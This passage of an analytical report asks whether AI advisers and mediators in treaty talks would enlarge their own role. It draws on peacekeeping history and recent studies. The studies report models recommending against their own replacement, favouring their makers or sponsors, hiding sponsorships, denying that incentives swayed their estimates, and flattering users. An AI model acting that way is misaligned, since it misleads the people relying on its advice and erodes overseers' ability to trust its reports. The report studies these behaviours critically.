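**Sinai.** In 1975 Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, mediated between Egypt and Israel over the Sinai peninsula. According to Lee, the United States refused new arms deals with Israel for about six months, until Israel made further concessions. American civilians then ran early-warning posts in the Sinai passes. The 1979 peace treaty, which followed the Camp David Accords, assigned the monitoring to the United Nations. President Carter promised both sides that the United States would arrange a substitute if the Security Council did not provide a force. The Soviet Union opposed a UN force, so Egypt and Israel created the Multinational Force and Observers in 1981. The new force had an American director-general and a large American contingent,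 and it was still in Sinai more than forty years later.

The monitors gave each state early warning of any surprise attack, and American aid gave both a reason to keep the treaty. By 1989 Egypt was receiving $1.3 billion a year in military aid and $815 million in economic aid. The arrangement also served the United States, which gained influence over both countries and weakened the Soviet Union's position.

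The order of events suggests that the Americans did not act purely out of self-interest. The treaty first offered the monitoring to another organisation, and the Americans took it on when that fell through. When the American defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted to bring the troops home in the early 2000s, Egypt and Israel objected. Both states seem to have wanted the troops there, though they may just have been used to relying on somebody else's soldiers. The long peace does not prove that the monitors were necessary. Beardsley's 2006 study argues that both states had learned from five wars how much harm fighting did, and that President Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in 1977 had already made peace a realistic possibility.

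In August 2025 the leaders of Armenia and Azerbaijan met President Trump in Washington, and their foreign ministers initialled a peace treaty. The two countries also agreed on a transit route through southern Armenia, called the Trump Route for International Peace and Prosperity, that would connect Azerbaijan with its exclave, Nakhchivan. Under a framework that Armenia and the United States published in January 2026, a company with a 74% American share would have the right to develop the route for 49 years, with a possible 50-year extension. Armenia would keep its sovereignty and its border controls.

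An outside operator addresses a real problem. Azerbaijan wanted passage that Armenia could not easily block, and Armenia feared losing control of the land. An American company with money in the route also gives the United States a reason to object if either side breaks the agreement. But the arrangement can also be read as serving the mediator, which left the talks with a majority stake in infrastructure, influence along Iran's border and a road named after its president.

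An earlier agreement on the same transit link helps to weigh the two readings. Russia mediated the 2020 ceasefire between Armenia and Azerbaijan, which put the Russian border service in charge of the transport links. Two rival mediators thus saw a need for an outsider, which suggests that the dispute created the need. The dispute explains much less well why each mediator chose itself. A clause like this may therefore be self-serving in whom it appoints to a post rather than in creating the post.

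**Gaza.** Trump's plan of September 2025 provided for a Board of Peace, which he would chair, to oversee Gaza's transitional administration and reconstruction. In November 2025 the United Nations Security Council endorsed the board in Resolution 2803 and authorised it and an international force until the end of 2027.

The argument that the role served as a guarantee rests on the order of the exchange. Hamas had to release its hostages at the start, while Israel would withdraw in stages, so Hamas gave up its main bargaining chip before receiving most of what it was promised. Few outsiders had as much influence over Israel as the American president, and a president who had publicly taken charge would lose face if the war resumed. Zartman describes this as a biased mediator's ability to "deliver" its own side.

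The board's charter, which Trump and other leaders signed in January 2026, goes further than that guarantee requires. It names Trump personally as chairman, without a fixed term, and doesn't limit the board's remit to Gaza. Member states serve for three years unless they contribute more than $1 billion in the first year. The guarantee depends on American money and military power, which Trump controls only while president. That can explain why the sitting president would chair the board, but not why he should remain chairman after leaving office.

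Beardsley's pattern takes years to appear, so the two agreements of 2025 can't yet confirm or contradict it.

### What carries over to an AI mediator

Walter's guarantors enforced settlements or verified compliance with them. An AI system could do some of the verifying, much as the early-warning posts did in Sinai, but it has no troops to send and no arms deals to withhold. Where a settlement held because of American aid, its success is little evidence of what an AI monitor could achieve. A vendor that cites the record of peacekeeping to promote its monitoring service would be relying on results that soldiers and money helped to produce.

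A state that guarantees a peace usually pays to do so, which limits how long it wants to stay. Beardsley notes that third parties willing to remain indefinitely are hard to find. The human record is therefore mostly about outsiders who left too early. An AI vendor would instead collect a fee for every year of service, and the record offers much less guidance on outsiders who are paid to remain.

The problem of dependence applies more directly to AI advisers. If the two fishing states stop training their own quota experts because an AI system does the work, their agreement will depend on that system staying available. Its owner may go bankrupt, double the price or retire the model. These risks exist even if the system had no interest in the role, just as Rwanda could come to depend on the mediators at Arusha without their wanting it to.

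The largest difference with AI advisers is in what the parties know about the mediator's interests. Egypt knew that the United States was Israel's ally, and the framework states the American share of the company, which Armenia can read. Each could decide whether the mediator's help was worth what the mediator wanted in return. An AI vendor's contracts can also be disclosed. But if a model has learned in training to favour AI-run solutions, the parties and the owner may both be unaware of it.

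Naming a mediator in an agreement does not guarantee that the parties will use it. The charter of the Organization of African Unity provided for a permanent commission of mediation, conciliation and arbitration. According to Zartman and Touval, its members never activated it and set up temporary committees instead. Two fishing states could ignore an AI review panel just as easily, but it would be harder for them to ignore a system that already issued their boats' licences.

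## Do AI models favour themselves, their makers or AI in general when they advise?

Researchers have looked for hidden preferences in AI models, mainly by comparing answers to pairs of questions that differ only in who would gain from the answer. They have studied preferences for the model itself, for its maker and for AI in general, each of which would affect the fishery treaty differently. A model that favours itself would recommend its own monitoring service over an equally good rival, while one that favours its maker might recommend any of that company's products. A model that favours AI in general would recommend an AI monitor over an equally good human commission, whoever sold the monitor.

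### Models favour the name they are given

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate itself, its maker or its own output above equal alternatives. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments that tested eight models for it. In many of them, the model received two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of words such as "love" and "war", and had to write one of the names after each word. On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured their own names in 87% to 98% of their answers, compared with the 50% expected of an even-handed model.

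GPT-4o's preference vanished when Lehr and colleagues used it through OpenAI's API, where nothing told the model its name. It then scored 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini. Adding one line telling the model that it was ChatGPT brought both scores back above 90%. When told it was Gemini instead, GPT-4o favoured the name GPT in only 0.2% of its answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash also mostly favoured whichever name it was given, although it became roughly neutral between Gemini and GPT when told that it was ChatGPT. Models told that they were Kingo, an invented model, preferred Kingo and its fictional maker, Ramp AI.

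Because a word task is far from advice, Lehr and colleagues also posed as managers and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate a job candidate who had praised one model and dismissed another, security software that ran on one of the models, and a medical chatbot. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the software 5.74 out of 7 if it ran on GPT and 5.62 if it ran on Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it rated the GPT version 5.60 and the Gemini version 5.88. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the models rated the option linked to their assigned identity significantly higher. Lehr and colleagues calculate that the ratings favoured that option 65.6% of the time. When they repeated half the experiments with an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, the figure fell only to 64.9%.

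The differences in ratings are small, and both models are now old. But because the preference changed with the name, an operator that calls its specialised adviser "TreatyGuide" in the instructions might give the model a mild preference for TreatyGuide without asking for one. This is an extrapolation, because Lehr and colleagues used the invented name only in the word task.

A model told "You are ChatGPT" may merely be playing the part of a loyal ChatGPT. Lehr and colleagues reject this explanation because instructing the model to be neutral made so little difference, but a model playing a part could also follow that instruction badly. The explanation hardly matters to the two states, since the advice is biased in the same direction either way.

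### Advice on the model's own replacement

The closest test of advice about an adviser's future role comes from Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked 23 models whether an organisation should replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better on average. Each model saw the same scores twice, once after being told it was the system in use and once after being told it was the proposed replacement.

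A model with a consistent standard would give the same answer both times. Migliarini and colleagues counted how often a model instead favoured itself in both roles, recommending against replacement when it was the old system and for replacement when it was the new one. Over 1,000 scenarios, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast. It was 20% for GPT-5.1 and 61% for its successor, GPT-5.2. Thirteen of the 23 models were above 40%. Random answers would produce this pattern 25% of the time, but they would be just as likely to favour the other system in both roles, which models did extremely rarely.

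The reversals were most common when the two systems' scores differed by less than two percentage points. That fits the fishery example, in which a slight interest in a larger role changes the recommendation only in close calls. The models cited switching costs and proven reliability when they were the system in use, but dismissed those costs and called the same small improvement a critical advantage when they were the replacement. An AI system that had run the cod allocation for a year could also cite switching costs and proven reliability to argue against handing the job to a human commission, and it might be right.

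Longer reasoning reduced the bias. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b recommended itself in both roles 70% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 38% at its highest. The bias also weakened when the prompt described the replacement as a continuation of the same model, and grew when the prompt described the two models as competitors.

These figures probably overstate what an ordinary adviser would do. Migliarini and colleagues describe the candidate as "advocating for installation", and a model in that role may argue for whichever side it is assigned, as a debater would. Both options were AI systems, so the test also cannot show whether a model would defend its post against a group of people or a fixed rule.

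### Preference for the maker

Evidence on whether models favour their makers is more recent and covers stronger models. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and used 25 question templates to have 21 of those companies' models discuss them. They registered the plan publicly before running the experiment. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI went easier on their own maker than on other companies. Finke and Casper found no such evidence for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

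Finke and Casper measure partiality on a scale from −1 to 1. A model would score 1 if it always defended its maker and always condemned everybody else. xAI's models scored 0.15, which Finke and Casper consider larger than it looks, because no usable model could come near 1.

A single answer rarely reveals the bias. In response to a story about a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, Claude Opus 4.7 advised the user to keep the subscription. Many fair-minded people would say the same. We can see the bias only by comparing many such answers with the model's answers about other companies.

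*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) used questions closer to everyday advice. Value leakage occurs when a model's own values influence its answer in a way the user doesn't want. In the paper's AI Bubble task, a user considering investing in a named AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

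In the AGI Tweet task, the user shows the model a post arguing that language models will not lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, and asks how likely any company is to get there with language models. Only the company tagged at the end of the post changes between versions. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave more favourable answers when the tag was Anthropic, even though the question was about any company. This makes it harder to defend Claude by saying that it took the earlier question to be about that particular investment.

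The Job Offer task shows how a model can tilt advice without recommending anything. A user with an interesting job has a better-paid but duller offer from another company, and asks only for research papers on how much interesting work matters. One relevant paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a better one. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. A judge model also scored Claude's summaries of the paper on a scale where 100 means a clear case for leaving. They scored 60 when the offer came from Anthropic and 53 when the user would be leaving Anthropic.

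Every paper on such a list could be real and relevant, so the two states could check each item and still miss the pattern. A list of treaty options without the fixed quota has the same problem.

In Agentic Grading, the last of these tasks, coding agents (which can open files and run programs) had to pick the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all four, but the file attributed them to different models at random, so a fair grader would pick each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and answers labelled GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on general questions but not on proofs. Both agents also preferred labels of more capable models, so some of the difference may come from relying on a model's reputation to judge its answers.

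| Maker of the model | News stories (Finke and Casper) | AI Bubble and Job Offer (Betley and colleagues) | Agentic Grading (Betley and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Favours own maker | Favours own maker | Favours own maker |
| OpenAI | Favours own maker | No bias found | Favours own maker on one of two datasets |
| Google | No evidence of bias | Slightly against own maker | No result reported |

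The results for OpenAI depend on the task, so a model that shows no bias on one question may still show it on another. Betley and colleagues also warn against ranking companies by these results. They developed most of the tasks on Claude models and chose them partly because those models showed a bias. A model that shows no bias may just have a weaker preference for its maker, and other preferences might still affect its answers. Betley and colleagues describe the effects of models favouring their own makers as small.

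An older benchmark, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues' *DarkBench* (2025), used 660 adversarial prompts to try to provoke this behaviour. On average, 14 models made their own maker or product look better in 29% of the relevant conversations, ranging from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4. In 77% of the conversations about retention, their replies encouraged a sense of friendship with the user. This might lead to more use, but it is not advice to extend a contract. Three of the tested models also judged the conversations, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the brand bias of Gemini models more leniently than the other two judges did.

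### Preference for AI as a whole

A model could treat every vendor fairly and still favour AI in general. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for top-five lists of things to invest in, study, work in or build a company around. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list about what to study or what start-up to build, but in only 41% of those about investment.

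Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear on such lists. The wording also made AI a more likely answer, since every question asked for the best or most promising current options.

Trabelsi and colleagues therefore turned to questions with recorded answers. They used American government files on jobs that employers wanted to fill with foreign workers, and matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs in the same occupation, state, industry and pay level. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and by 3.5% for the others. The researchers then changed only a job's title. An AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2%, while the actual difference between matched jobs was 2.7%.

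The recorded figure in this comparison is the prevailing wage, a standard rate for the occupation and area, not the employer's actual pay. If employers exceed that rate by more for AI specialists than for other staff, some of the apparent bias reflects a real difference in pay.

A third experiment avoids that problem. The models estimated how many degrees and certificates university programmes had awarded, and their estimates were 28% more generous for AI programmes than for matched programmes in neighbouring fields such as computer science. New programmes are hard to predict, but the gap was still 15% among programmes with a record from the year before. All 11 models favoured AI in both the salary and the degree experiments, though these may not be 11 independent results, since the models probably learned from much of the same text.

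These models put the salary increase for an AI title at 10.2%, when the real difference is 2.7%, so they overstated the salary by a factor of about 1.073 (1.102/1.027). If an adviser in the fishery talks overrated AI-run options by the same factor, the AI-run allocation, which is worth 98 to the states, would look as if it were worth 105. The adviser would then recommend it over the human commission, which is worth 104. Nobody has shown that a bias in salary estimates carries over to treaty options, but a bias of this size would be enough to change the advice here, even if the adviser gave no weight to its own role.

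Whether a model overrates AI as a career is also a different question from whether it would hand a decision to an AI system. The second question is closer to the choice between a human commission and an AI-run allocation. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested models on it in two ways.

Bo and colleagues first asked eight models from 2024 to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. Every model rated the humans higher on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. When the researchers called the algorithm an "LLM agent", a system built on a language model, its ratings fell further.

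Then they showed the models ten past predictions by a human and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, and asked them to bet on one of the two for the next prediction. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a careful model would have bet on the human half the time. For predictions of students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm 70% of the time. The imbalance was smallest for heart disease, where they chose the algorithm in 53% of cases and the human in 35%, and expressed no preference in the rest. Most of the models therefore favoured algorithms when asked to bet, even though they had recommended humans when asked for an opinion.

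In January 2026 Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments with six newer models from the GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 families. These models were much better at betting on the stronger side and retained only a borderline preference for the algorithm. In the trust ratings, by contrast, they rated the algorithm higher more often than the old models had, and the average gap between humans and algorithms was close to zero.

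The rerun suggests that current models judge well when they can see a track record. The parties to a new treaty usually have no such record to give an adviser, because neither the human commission nor the AI-run allocation has operated yet. The adviser would have to rely on its general opinion, and in the newer models that opinion had shifted towards algorithms.

### Models told to favour a sponsor

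Nobody asked the models for any of these preferences. Operators can also instruct a model to favour certain options, and models often comply at the user's expense. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The instructions suggested, but did not require, that the assistant prioritise airlines whose tickets earned its owner a commission. The user then asked it to recommend one of two flights, of which the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

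Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. The Austrian repair shops also charged more when they thought an insurer would pay. An AI adviser might likewise recommend a treaty monitor more often if outside governments were paying for it.

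In another of their experiments, a student asked for help with a maths problem that the model could solve, and the instructions encouraged the model to promote a paid study service when the student needed one. Every model tried to solve the problem, but most still promoted the service at least some of the time, including Gemini 3 Pro in 31% of cases. The GPT models and Llama 4 Maverick did not. An adviser with similar instructions might work out a good fixed quota for the two states and then add an unnecessary monitoring service.

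The operator's instructions seem to matter more than the presence of a sponsor. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models told to persuade used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books. Without that instruction, they described both in almost the same way. Users can also influence the recommendations. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a short request from the user removed the sponsored recommendations in all twelve models.

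These effects are much larger than the preferences models show for their makers without being instructed to, although the scales are not strictly comparable. A commercial adviser's hidden instructions are therefore a more immediate concern for a negotiator than anything the model picked up in training.

### How often models disclose the influence

An adviser with an interest can still be useful if it discloses that interest, because the parties can then discount its advice. AI models often don't disclose theirs. In tests by Wu and colleagues, when users asked to book a particular flight and the model brought up a sponsored alternative, the model concealed the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus concealed it in 98% of these cases, although it was among the models most reluctant to recommend the expensive flight. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about prices,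 stopovers or flight times. The models misled users by leaving out the sponsorship, which a fact-check would not catch.

Disclosure was also rare when nobody had told the model to hide anything. In the Job Offer task, most models mentioned a possible bias in less than 1% of their answers or reasoning summaries. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a conflict of interest more often, in 55% of its answers when Anthropic had made the offer, but in only 6% when the user already worked at Anthropic. In 500 runs each, the grading agents never told the user that labels had influenced their choices.

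In the AI Bubble task, Claude models often wrote that working for Anthropic gave them a conflict of interest, but they hardly ever said whether it had changed their estimate. A reader could easily take such a remark to mean that the model had corrected for the bias.

Betley and colleagues found the most striking denials in a task about moral values. A user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and adds that an estimate on one side of a threshold will trigger a donation to a good cause. In one run, the donation required an estimate below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, revised its assumptions several times while insisting that it was giving its honest best estimate, and finished at 36 million. Across the questions, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that would trigger the donation about 90% of the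 time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time. Gemini often wrote in its reasoning that it was aiming for the donation, while Claude usually denied that the donation had any influence.

When Betley and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to pick at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends, its choices closely followed the preferences it had stated elsewhere (a correlation of 0.82). Giving the model access to a clock, whose digits could have served as a random number, reduced the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often decided what the digits meant after seeing them. Two states that needed to break a tie between equal proposals would therefore have reason to toss a coin rather than ask such a model to choose.

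The denials are not necessarily lies. Betley and colleagues suggest that a model may intend to be unbiased but be unable to detect that it is failing. They also consider that training may have taught models not to admit such influences by punishing them when they did. Either way, a model's assurance that its advice is neutral is weak evidence that it is.

### What could explain the preferences

The most charitable explanation is that AI often deserves the recommendation. This explanation fits the newer models in Bo and colleagues' rerun, which mostly favoured whichever predictor had the better record. It fits the degree estimates less well, because the models overestimated the actual numbers by more for AI programmes than for similar programmes. AI's merits cannot explain why a rating changes when only the model's assigned name changes.

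Text frequency better explains the general preference for AI. Trabelsi and colleagues point out that public discussion links AI with growth and innovation, and a model trained on much of this discussion could repeat the link. Even the tests of self-preference show traces of this. When told that it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o still favoured Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, over OpenAI's Sam Altman in the word task. But frequency alone would push all models towards the same famous companies, so it can't explain why xAI's and DeepSeek's models are more lenient towards their own makers.

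Something in each company's training must therefore contribute. Betley and colleagues note that the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude discusses the company's mission at length and calls Claude "central to Anthropic's commercial success", although it also says that Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when helping users. OpenAI's equivalent document rules out revenue for OpenAI as an aim in itself. This difference between the documents would explain why Claude and GPT models behaved differently in Betley and colleagues' tasks, but not why OpenAI's models also protect their maker, as Finke and Casper found.

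A model may not need any such document to favour its maker. If it associates itself with good things, as in Lehr and colleagues' experiments, and knows who made it, some of the approval could spread to the maker. Gemini's slight tilt against Google shows that this doesn't always happen. Finke and Casper leave open whether companies trained the behaviour deliberately, produced it by accident or made no choice that caused it.

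The explanation that models have a goal of staying in use has the weakest support. Migliarini and colleagues connect their results to the theory that capable systems will try to preserve themselves because they can't achieve anything once switched off. But their models argued for whichever system they were told they were, and Lehr and colleagues' models transferred their preference to a rival after one sentence. It should be harder to make a system with a lasting goal favour a rival. Longer reasoning also reduced the reversals, whereas a model pursuing a goal should do so more effectively with more time to think. Neither argument rules out such a goal in a more capable model, especially one that could recognise a test. In Betley and colleagues' donation task, models showed less bias on average when a note told them they were being evaluated.

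The explanations predict different behaviour in the fishery talks. If the adviser had learned a preference for AI from text, it would favour any AI monitor over the human commission. Loyalty to its maker would affect its advice only if that company, or a product built on its model, was among the candidates. If the adviser preferred whatever name it had been assigned, it would favour its own product when that was an option, and an operator could change this preference by editing the line that names it.

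### The test that is missing

In these experiments, no model advises negotiating parties on what its own role should be after the negotiation. Migliarini and colleagues asked about a system's future, but the organisation in question had nobody to bargain with and could choose only between AI systems. Bo and colleagues offered a choice between a human and an algorithm, but the algorithm was not the model giving the advice. Wu and colleagues' assistant had a paying sponsor and a customer, but a ticket sale gave it no further work.

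The results could shift in either direction in real talks. Much writing about mediation stresses neutrality, so a model might behave more carefully when asked about a peace treaty than about software upgrades. But treaty terms involve many close calls without a measurable right answer, and Migliarini and colleagues saw the most reversals under those conditions.

How a company deploys its model can also affect what the model favours. GPT-4o favoured its own name on OpenAI's website but not through the API. Betley and colleagues found that giving Claude the instructions from Anthropic's public chatbot often greatly reduced its bias in the donation task. A test of the model alone could therefore miss a preference that the deployed adviser has, or find one that it lacks.

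## Have AI mediators or negotiation advisers been seen to enlarge their role?

In four recent studies of AI mediators and negotiation advisers, researchers reported no system trying to enlarge its role. This is weak evidence that such systems wouldn't try, because the studies didn't test for it. The researchers fixed the AI's role in advance, and none of the agreements had a lasting post to fill. The studies are more informative about what people gain, and what they resist, when they can hand more of a negotiation to an AI.

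### When handing over more could be good advice

Zhu and colleagues ran bargaining games in which each of three players held coloured chips whose values only that player knew. On each turn, one player offered a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. Each game lasted nine turns, and every participant played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Participants could ignore the help on any turn. The adviser suggested a move and gave reasons, and the player could change it. The coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but not overrule it.

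In an earlier experiment with the same game, groups without AI captured about 54% of the largest possible joint gain. Access to the delegate raised that share by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser. The delegate's effect was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033), but not after Zhu and colleagues corrected for three comparisons (p = 0.10). Players still preferred the adviser to the delegate, and 15% chose the coach and 21% wanted no AI help in another game.

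Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to how players used the advice. Players who asked the adviser for an offer sent it unchanged 71% of the time, and when they did change it, they made the trade smaller more often than larger. Only 31% revised an offer after hearing from the coach. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, players who consulted the coach kept their first choice 96% of the time.

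This explanation is incomplete, though. Accepted offers that came from the AI were about as numerous and as valuable in the adviser games as in the delegate games. The larger difference was in the offers that people made without AI, which created 3.11 points of joint gain per accepted trade in the delegate games and 2.68 in the adviser games. The delegates' bolder offers may have changed what everyone considered a normal trade. The better bargainers may also have chosen to play by hand when the alternative was giving up control. The time limit also put the adviser and the coach at a disadvantage, since players had 60 seconds to make an offer and the AI took about ten of them to reply.

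If the adviser had told its player to let a delegate take over, the advice might well have been good for the group. It is less clear that it would have been good for the player, because in the delegate games, players who never used the AI for their offers did slightly better than those who did (0.218 against 0.201 on the study's scale). An adviser works for one party, so a gain for the group is not enough to justify its recommendation. However, advice to delegate could be bad without necessarily being self-serving.

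### Preparing one party for the talks

Mediators often speak to each party alone before a joint session, to help that party work out its priorities. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, tested a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to do this. In their first study, 38 students prepared for a fictional dispute with two roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the AI for eight to ten minutes and 18 to a professional mediator.

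The students rated their trust and confidence on five-point scales before and after. Trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the humans. Confidence in an outcome that would suit everyone also rose in both groups. The part of the system that only estimated students' preferences had an error 36% lower than the human mediators'. Nobody went on to negotiate, so these results show how prepared people felt but not whether they reached better agreements.

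The AI also affirmed people more often than the human mediators did. About 37% of its messages contained some affirmation, compared with 19% of theirs. Students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (by 0.20 points on average), while those who had talked to a person rated them as less important (by 0.36). Bergen and Kraus read the first change as a sign of entrenchment. If they are right, a preparation tool could increase the demand for mediation without recommending it, because parties who arrive more attached to their positions are harder to bring together.

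A second module checked every message before the student saw it and rejected only 2.6% of them. Bergen and Kraus concluded that each compliment could be acceptable alone while the harm came from their accumulation. The same weakness is central to Oberman's model of growing reliance, in which every message passes when checked individually.

For the second study, with 22 new students, Bergen and Kraus told the system to affirm less and to challenge vague answers. The share of affirming messages fell to 17%. The students' confidence in their own negotiating rose significantly, but their trust in the mediator rose only from 3.00 to 3.41, which was not significant. With so few students, the lack of a significant rise in trust could be due to chance. It is also possible that users gain less trust in a less flattering adviser, in which case a company that selects its product by how much users trust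 it would tend to bring the flattery back.

### An AI mediator between two sides

Only one of the four studies put an AI mediator into a live dispute. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller accused of sending the wrong basketball jersey. GPT-4o played the angry buyer. A mediator based on OpenAI's GPT-5 joined 55 of the disputes, an untrained person hired online joined 50, and 59 had no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about each issue.

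The seller or the buyer walked away in 47% of the disputes with the AI mediator, 58% of those with a human mediator and 54% of those with none, differences small enough to be due to chance. Negative feeling in the seller's messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI mediator spoke, while the human mediators made no significant difference. However, another model scored the messages, and its scores matched human readers' moderately well for anger and hardly at all for fear. When the two sides cared about different things, so that a trade could help both, the AI mediator also seemed to find more joint value than the human mediators, though the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

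The study comes close to the question of role when it compares how often AI and human mediators intervened. Hale and Gratch told both to let the parties settle the dispute themselves if possible, and said they didn't have to speak every turn. The AI spoke 7.1 times per dispute and the humans 6.2 times. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the humans. Hale and Gratch remark that this resembles evaluative mediation, in which the mediator proposes solutions as well as helping the parties talk.

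So the AI took a larger part in the conversation than an untrained person with the same instructions, but nothing suggests that it spoke more in order to enlarge its role. A smaller model rated the need for a message from one to ten, and the mediator spoke whenever the rating was above seven, a threshold the researchers had chosen. The extra suggestions may also have caused the extra joint value.

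The mediator suggested that the seller offer a 20% store credit and, separately, that the buyer pay for return shipping. Neither was among the four issues the parties had to settle, which were the refund, the two reviews and the apologies. An adviser's role can grow when it adds issues, but these additions gave the mediator nothing further to do and look like ordinary attempts to find a deal. They do show that a mediator that writes freely will bring in terms nobody asked about, and it would need that ability to propose a standing AI monitor.

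*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, by Hale, Kim and colleagues, had no AI mediator in its live disputes. The researchers first gave GPT-4 transcripts of finished disputes over the same jersey and asked when it would have stepped in. GPT-4 rated the need to intervene higher in disputes that later failed (5.5 out of 10) than in those that ended in a deal (3.2). Of 106 people who compared its messages with those of untrained human mediators, 71 preferred the AI's.

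They then collected 98 live disputes with human mediators and checked how closely the timing of each mediator's interventions matched what GPT-4o would have done. In the half that matched more closely, 11% of the disputes ended without a deal, against 29% in the other half. Easy disputes could explain some of this difference. If a conversation stays calm and neither the mediator nor GPT-4o would step in, the two match perfectly and the parties probably settle anyway.

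The human mediators also rated their own contribution more highly than the buyers and sellers did. A mediator may therefore overestimate how much the parties still need it, even when no contract is at stake.

### Could any of these systems have asked to stay?

| Study | What the AI could write | Could it have proposed a continuing role? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Trades, decisions to accept or decline, and reasons | Only as a remark among its reasons; the deals consisted of chips |
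| Bergen and Kraus | Short questions and comments to one party | Only by disobeying an instruction not to offer solutions |
| Hale and Gratch | Free messages to both parties | Yes in the chat, but the final deal had no place for it |
| Hale and colleagues | Ratings and messages that no disputant received | No |

Hale and Gratch's mediator had the most freedom, but its task offered little chance of a continuing role. A jersey dispute is over once the buyer has the refund and both reviews are gone, whereas a fishery treaty lasts for years and somebody has to measure the catch. The mediator could still have offered to check a week later that both reviews were gone. The categories that Hale and Gratch report for its messages include suggested actions, procedures and trade-offs, but none for further work by the mediator, so they would have counted such an offer under another category.

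For *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026), the Institute for Integrated Transitions, which works on conflict resolution, gave six leading models three scenarios based on its work in Mexico, Sudan and Syria, and scored their advice on ten dimensions. The average score was 37.1 out of 100, up from 26.7 a year earlier. ChatGPT scored highest with 47.0, still below the pass mark of 50. These low scores are a reason not to rely on the models alone, but they are not evidence that the advice was self-serving.

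### So far, people have proposed the larger roles

Human experts already suggest giving AI some of the roles that a self-serving adviser would want. In *AI and the Future of Mediation*, which draws on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds list monitoring after an agreement among the tasks that AI could support, along with translation, combining scattered information and exploring scenarios. They also want mediators to keep control of the process, and warn that AI tools could undermine neutrality and confidentiality.

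Practising mediators are also interested in AI help, within limits. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professionals, most of them in the United States, for *MedAIting with the Mediators*. Sixteen were interested in an AI co-mediator that would support a session without taking it over. Ten wanted live help with notes or questions, and four wanted a first draft of the agenda. One suggested that an AI could profile the parties before the mediation. Garcia Ayala and colleagues doubt such tools would reduce mediators' work, because somebody would have to supervise the AI, defend its suggestions to the parties and sometimes disagree with it.

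In the real negotiations described earlier, too, a person chose what the AI would do, both in the lease dispute and in Dmitriev's account of preparing for talks.

This makes any future case harder to interpret, because an adviser that proposed an AI monitor for the fishery treaty might be repeating what Atalan and colleagues, or people like them, had written.

### Three reasons for growing dependence

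An adviser's role can also grow because its users come to rely on it. They may do so because the tool is good, because their own skills fade, or because the advice encourages dependence. Records of how often people use the tool can't distinguish between these causes.

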